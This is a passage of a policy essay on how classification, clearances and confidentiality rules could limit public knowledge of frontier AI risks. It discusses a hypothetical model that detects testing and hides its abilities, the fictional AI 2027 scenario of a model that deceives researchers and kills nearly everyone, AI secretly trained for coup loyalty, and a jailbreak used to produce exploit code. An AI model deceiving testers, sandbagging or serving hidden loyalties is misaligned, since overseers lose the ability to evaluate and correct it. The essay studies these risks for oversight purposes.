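Once information reaches a publisher, companies face some of the same obstacles as the government. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from publishing Ford's internal documents because the order would have been a prior restraint, even though employees had probably broken their agreements by supplying them. But in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that an order against posting stolen trade secrets online can be constitutional. Most leading AI companies are based in California, so a publisher there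 couldn't rely on the Ford decision.

The two agreements differ most in how a judge treats the secret. If OpenAI sued a former researcher for revealing a model's design, it would have to show that the design was secret and, in a trade secret case, that secrecy made it valuable. The researcher's lawyers could normally see the evidence under a confidentiality order and call experts to dispute it. Danny Stillman's lawyer, by contrast, couldn't count on being allowed to read even his client's manuscript. Arbitration would keep more of a company dispute out of public view, but the arbitrator would still decide whether the information was secret, without deferring to the company.

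Lawsuits by outsiders can also bring out company secrets. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI said the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company can ask the judge to seal sensitive records, but its employees' confidentiality agreements won't excuse it from handing over evidence under a court order.

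## What a classified AI workforce would mean for public knowledge

California can demand OpenAI's records because they belong to a private company. If the federal government had classified them, it could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. The state's lawyers would then probably never read them. This rarely comes up now because most people who build frontier models don't work with classified information. It would come up more often if their companies took on more secret contracts or the government took over development of the most advanced models.

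### How AI researchers could come under clearance

Companies already need cleared engineers to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The number of these engineers will probably grow under *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in early June. He told officials to plan AI computing centers with "high security requirements" and to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. An expert who saw secrets in that work would return to a company or university with a lifelong duty to protect them. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public won't be able to read the whole policy.

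The memorandum also offers help to AI companies that have no classified contracts. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect their technology, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies can decline. An employee who has only been vetted doesn't receive a clearance or sign the SF-312, and what that employee learns at work still belongs to the company.

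Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the vetting to the job. Most employees would need only checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for weapons-related abilities would answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, would go through something close to a clearance investigation.

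California law complicates this because it gives job applicants the right to request an outside investigator's report. Just Security suggests that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would stop a spy from learning what investigators know, but it would also remove a protection that clearance holders usually have, the right to see the reasons for a decision and appeal it. A safety researcher who lost access this way couldn't tell whether the reason was having a relative abroad or criticizing management.

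The companies are also tightening their own security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its superintelligence team works.

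### The export-control letter of June 12

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

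According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the officials' security concern. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, but the finding is specific, and other researchers with the Amazon report could check it.

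On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. DW reports that Lutnick tied the withdrawal to security commitments by the company. Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to show them its misuse reports before publishing them, though officials get no power to edit the reports.

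The legal basis for the letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, but because Lutnick has withdrawn the controls, a court may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

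The letter limited who could examine a model based on employees' nationality, regardless of their individual conduct. It didn't classify any information or concern anyone's opinions. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are now citizens, so the letter would have affected a smaller share. But normally only citizens can get a clearance. If the government required one for all frontier work, many of the people best able to find a model's faults would lose access to it for much longer than 18 days.

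### The case for a secured government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, made the best-known argument for such a requirement that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research, improve very quickly and give whichever country controls them a decisive military advantage. He thinks China could easily steal both the systems' weights and the algorithmic ideas behind them, and that no startup can defend itself against a major intelligence service.

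Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. AI companies would take part much as defense contractors do, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. They would hold clearances, work in separate compartments under constant monitoring, and be less free to leave.

Two of his arguments go beyond ordinary military secrecy. He argues that a country can slow down when a model looks dangerous only if its rivals haven't stolen its secrets. He also argues that elected officials, courts and a military chain of command are safer guardians of powerful AI than a chief executive. People who want more caution in AI development should take the first argument seriously, since a stolen model comes without its developer's safety plans.

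OpenAI staff have described the weakness he worries about. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the matter who say that employees raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source. If competition stops companies from protecting themselves, the government has a good reason to set security standards, but that doesn't mean everyone who works there needs a clearance.

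That depends on what needs protecting. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and described five levels of security. They concluded that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Many of their recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and limiting the ways to reach them, concern machines.

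Weights are enormous files, so a company can guard them closely without restricting what most of its employees say. An algorithmic insight, such as a cheaper way to train a model, may fit into two sentences that an engineer can repeat over dinner or take to a new job. To protect insights, a company has to separate teams and limit what employees publish and where they work next. The case for requiring security clearances for most of a company's researchers therefore rests mainly on protecting insights. But insights lose their value fastest, because competitors keep discovering them independently. Officials can ordinarily classify information for 10 years, and few training tricks are likely to stay valuable that long.

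### The warnings about secrecy and power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander and colleagues. In this fictional scenario, a leading American company keeps its best models to itself, and the public's idea of what AI can do falls months behind. After China steals one model, the government tightens security, and the company pushes out employees who seem likely to warn outsiders. Researchers then find evidence that the newest model has been deceiving them, which the public learns only because somebody leaks a memo to a newspaper. A small committee of officials and executives decides whether to continue. In one ending they do, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

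The story shows how much could depend on a single illegal disclosure, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. By that point in the scenario, the people who understand the problem are not allowed to discuss it in public, and others who could object don't know it exists.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, are more concerned about the humans in charge. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems could do their work instead. A leader might openly make the systems obey him alone, an insider might secretly train them to be loyal to someone, or a small group might have sole access to abilities that nobody else could counter. The paper recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties and giving several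 independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

These dangers exist in private companies too, and Aschenbrenner is right that voters can't remove a chief executive. But his confidence in government depends on checks that don't work without information. The intelligence committees knew for years about the collection of Americans' phone records and didn't stop it, and a president dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. Outsiders would struggle to check a secret project run by the same executive branch that appoints the inspectors and grants the clearances.

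The government could control AI without keeping it secret. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the political left for nationalizing the AI companies, partly because he sees them embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State. A civilian agency could own a model and publish its test results, as NIST publishes much of its research. But the main legal obstacle to classifying a model's design is that the government doesn't own or control it, and government ownership would remove that obstacle. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes the nuclear analogies that make a secret weapons program seem like the natural template.

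### A researcher finds that a model deceives its testers

Suppose an AI company has trained a model it hasn't released. One of the company's researchers holds a Top Secret clearance because she also works on a Pentagon project. She discovers that the model detects when someone is testing it and hides abilities it uses at other times.

Who controls this finding depends on whose work she was doing when she made it. If she was running the company's own tests at its own expense, the finding belongs to the company. Her clearance doesn't change that, because people with clearances can still learn things that aren't secret. If she was working under the Pentagon contract, the government can control the finding because she produced it for the government. If she noticed the behavior in a company test and then confirmed it with classified tasks supplied by the NSA, officials could classify the confirmation,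 but they couldn't classify her original observation on their own authority.

For the contract work, officials could probably classify at least part of the finding. An enemy who knew exactly what made the model hide its abilities might be able to trigger that behavior in a military system, so it is reasonable to keep the trigger secret. The case for classifying the bare fact that the model deceives testers is much weaker. Officials are not allowed to classify it to spare the company or the Pentagon embarrassment, but that motive would be hard to prove.

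A company's confidentiality agreement covers a researcher's findings if they belong to the company. If a finding is classified, the SF-312, the government's nondisclosure agreement for classified information, applies as well. If she has also signed Form 4414, which covers sensitive compartmented information, she may have to submit even a general essay on deceptive models for prepublication review.

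She writes a six-page paper. The company reads it first and can refuse to let her publish its information. If the company approves, the paper goes to the Defense Department for review, and perhaps then to the NSA. She can contest any deletions, first within the department and then in court, where arguing that the public needs to know won't help her. Separately, she could challenge the classification itself within the agency and then appeal to the interagency panel.

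She can speak sooner to people who are cleared and need to know, such as her manager on the project or the Pentagon's inspector general. A federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. They may report it to any member of Congress, although classified details can go only to someone authorized to receive them. That law excludes work for intelligence agencies, so a finding from an NSA project would have to go through the "urgent concern" procedure. Officials might call her warning a disagreement about policy. She would have a stronger complaint if the company had told the government that the model passed its tests despite knowing about the deception, because that could be fraud.

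She could not take classified evidence to METR, to a friend at another AI company or to California's attorney general. SB 53 could protect a report to the attorney general if the finding belonged only to the company and met the law's conditions. If her agency later revoked her clearance, *Egan* would make it hard to argue in court that it did so because of her warning.

Suppose a colleague gives the classified memo to a reporter, who has never promised the government secrecy. Officials could stop publication only with evidence that it would cause direct and immediate harm. They probably wouldn't have that evidence against an article reporting that the model deceives its testers, but they might against one that explained how to disable a weapon already in use. Prosecutors could charge the colleague under the Espionage Act, and might try to charge the reporter too.

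The reporter would also have trouble checking the story. Independent experts wouldn't have access to the model, and cleared experts who did couldn't confirm the memo's contents. The company could call the article misleading without releasing anything that would let readers judge.

### Review times and model releases

The researcher's paper would be most useful before the company replaced the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, followed by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and, on June 9, Fable 5. On average, a new model came out every 41 days. Counting only new generations, the gap was 383 days, from Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 to Fable 5.

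The table compares these intervals with the review times former officials reported in *Edgar v. Haines* and with the target in Form 4414. In the table, 30 working days equal 42 calendar days and a month equals 30.4 days.

| Review | Approximate length | Intervals between models (41 days) | Intervals between generations (383 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 4414 target | 42 days | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Timothy Edgar's book | 3 months | 2.2 | 0.2 |
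| Richard Immerman's history | 6 months | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Mark Fallon's book | 7 months | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Melvin Goodman's slowest review | 11 months | 8.1 | 0.9 |

These comparisons probably exaggerate the delay for a short paper. All four authors had written long manuscripts and were unhappy enough to sue, and most of Goodman's other reviews took less than two months. The 41-day figure also comes from one company in a busy period and leaves out its smaller models and one it released only to selected organizations. But the table doesn't include the company's own review or any appeal.

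Which interval is more relevant depends on the finding. If a minor update removes the deception, a paper delayed by six months describes a problem that no longer exists. If the cause lies in how the company trains all its models, the paper could still be important a year later, but by then the developer would have released several more models with the same fault.

Even if the review finished on time, the paper could come out too late to inform the most important decision, whether to give the model to trusted partners. Under Order 14409, the government can examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with them. If the researcher submitted her paper on the first day, the reviewers could meet their 42-day target and still finish 12 days after the partners received the model. The June letter shows that officials can act faster when they want to, since they imposed,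 amended and withdrew worldwide controls in less than half the time the Form 4414 target allows.

### What the public would stop hearing

Technical publishing would decline first. AI companies have published many of the known examples of models deceiving testers or exploiting flaws in how they are graded, often because their researchers wanted others to study the problem. A cleared researcher could still publish unclassified work, but each paper might need several approvals. Many researchers would choose safer subjects, as Edgar and his fellow plaintiffs said they had.

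Public resignations would reveal less. Jacob Coxon could still have said under the SF-312 that AI might kill everyone, but under Form 4414 he might have had to submit his statement for review and wait six weeks. He also couldn't have cited a classified incident as his reason, so officials could have dismissed him as merely anxious.

To continue testing, outside evaluators such as METR's staff would need sponsors and security clearances. The executive branch would therefore decide which critics could examine its own project.

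Researchers would also learn less from one another. People who move between AI companies, as Coxon did between OpenAI and Anthropic, know what is normal elsewhere. A cleared researcher who changed jobs might keep the clearance but would lose the need to know about the old project and couldn't discuss it with new colleagues. Aschenbrenner would count this as a benefit, because such conversations also spread algorithmic insights. But the restriction would make it harder to notice that two companies had the same dangerous problem.

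The public would still have several other sources of information. Anyone can test a product on sale, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, though this reveals little about a more capable model that the developer keeps for itself or the military. Foreign models would give a rough minimum for what American ones can do. The victims of an accident would also be free to talk. If a secret model broke into a company like Hugging Face, officials couldn't classify what that company found on its own servers.

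Investors would still get some information. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that it expects to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Shareholders could sue a company that hid a serious commercial risk. But federal securities rules keep classified information out of public filings, so investors in a company with a secret government project might learn that the contract was large but learn very little about what the model did.

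Congress could still hold open hearings and publish budgets. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in June 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. Few members have followed his example, partly because their colleagues can punish them by taking away committee seats.

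### Remedies

A binding deadline for review would be the simplest improvement. For a short paper on a safety problem, 10 working days is realistic, since the Defense Department already asks authors to submit articles that far ahead. If the agency missed the deadline, the author could publish everything except specific passages, such as the trigger in the researcher's paper, for which a named official had certified in writing that they were classified and why. Reviewers would still have an incentive to mark too much, so the author would need a quick appeal.

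That appeal should go to people outside the agency running the project. A panel of cleared scientists and lawyers could judge whether a deletion protected a military system or only the reputation of the people who bought it. The existing interagency panel has a huge backlog, and its members are officials of the agencies that do the classifying, so a panel for AI would need its own staff, members with fixed terms and the power to order a release. The president could still overrule it, but would have to do so openly.

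The Manhattan Project set a good precedent for unclassified summaries. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a long technical account by the physicist Henry Smyth of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, approved the report partly because it showed scientists which facts they could discuss and which they couldn't. Summaries of AI tests could likewise disclose that a model had deceived its testers, how often it did so and whether the developer had fixed the problem, without revealing what triggered the deception.

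The weakness is that an agency can write a reassuring summary of an alarming report. An outside evaluator who had read the full report could sign the summary or attach a dissent, and could state how important the deleted evidence was, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions. Officials should also have to publish on a fixed schedule. Smyth's report came out after the government had used the bomb, too late for the public to have a say in that decision.

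Those evaluators would need clearances, and the government has not yet settled how to choose evaluators even for unclassified work. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for an independent external auditor at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they must apply. Auditors picked by the company may want to please it, and the executive branch can suspend the access of auditors it clears, as Trump did at SentinelOne. Congress could reduce this danger by choosing some evaluators itself and requiring a written reason and a hearing before anyone took away their access.

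The accord's signers accepted that turning their promises into law might make sense. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an interagency group that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in 120 days, which would be about February 1, 2027. Rules for cleared auditors would be much easier to write before a secret project exists than after its managers get used to working without them.

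Protected reports to Congress would help the researcher most directly. Lawmakers could add dangerous behavior by an AI system to the definition of an urgent concern, so that no agency could dismiss her warning as a policy disagreement. They could also let her take it straight to the intelligence committees without first following an agency's instructions, and could extend the defense contractor law to people who work for the NSA. The committees would need their own technical staff, or they would have to ask the NSA whether she was right.

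The committees would also have to be willing to tell the public. House and Senate rules let the intelligence committees vote to release classified information. If the president objects, the full House or Senate can decide. Lawmakers have hardly ever used this power against a president's wishes, and a committee that received the researcher's report could keep it secret for years.
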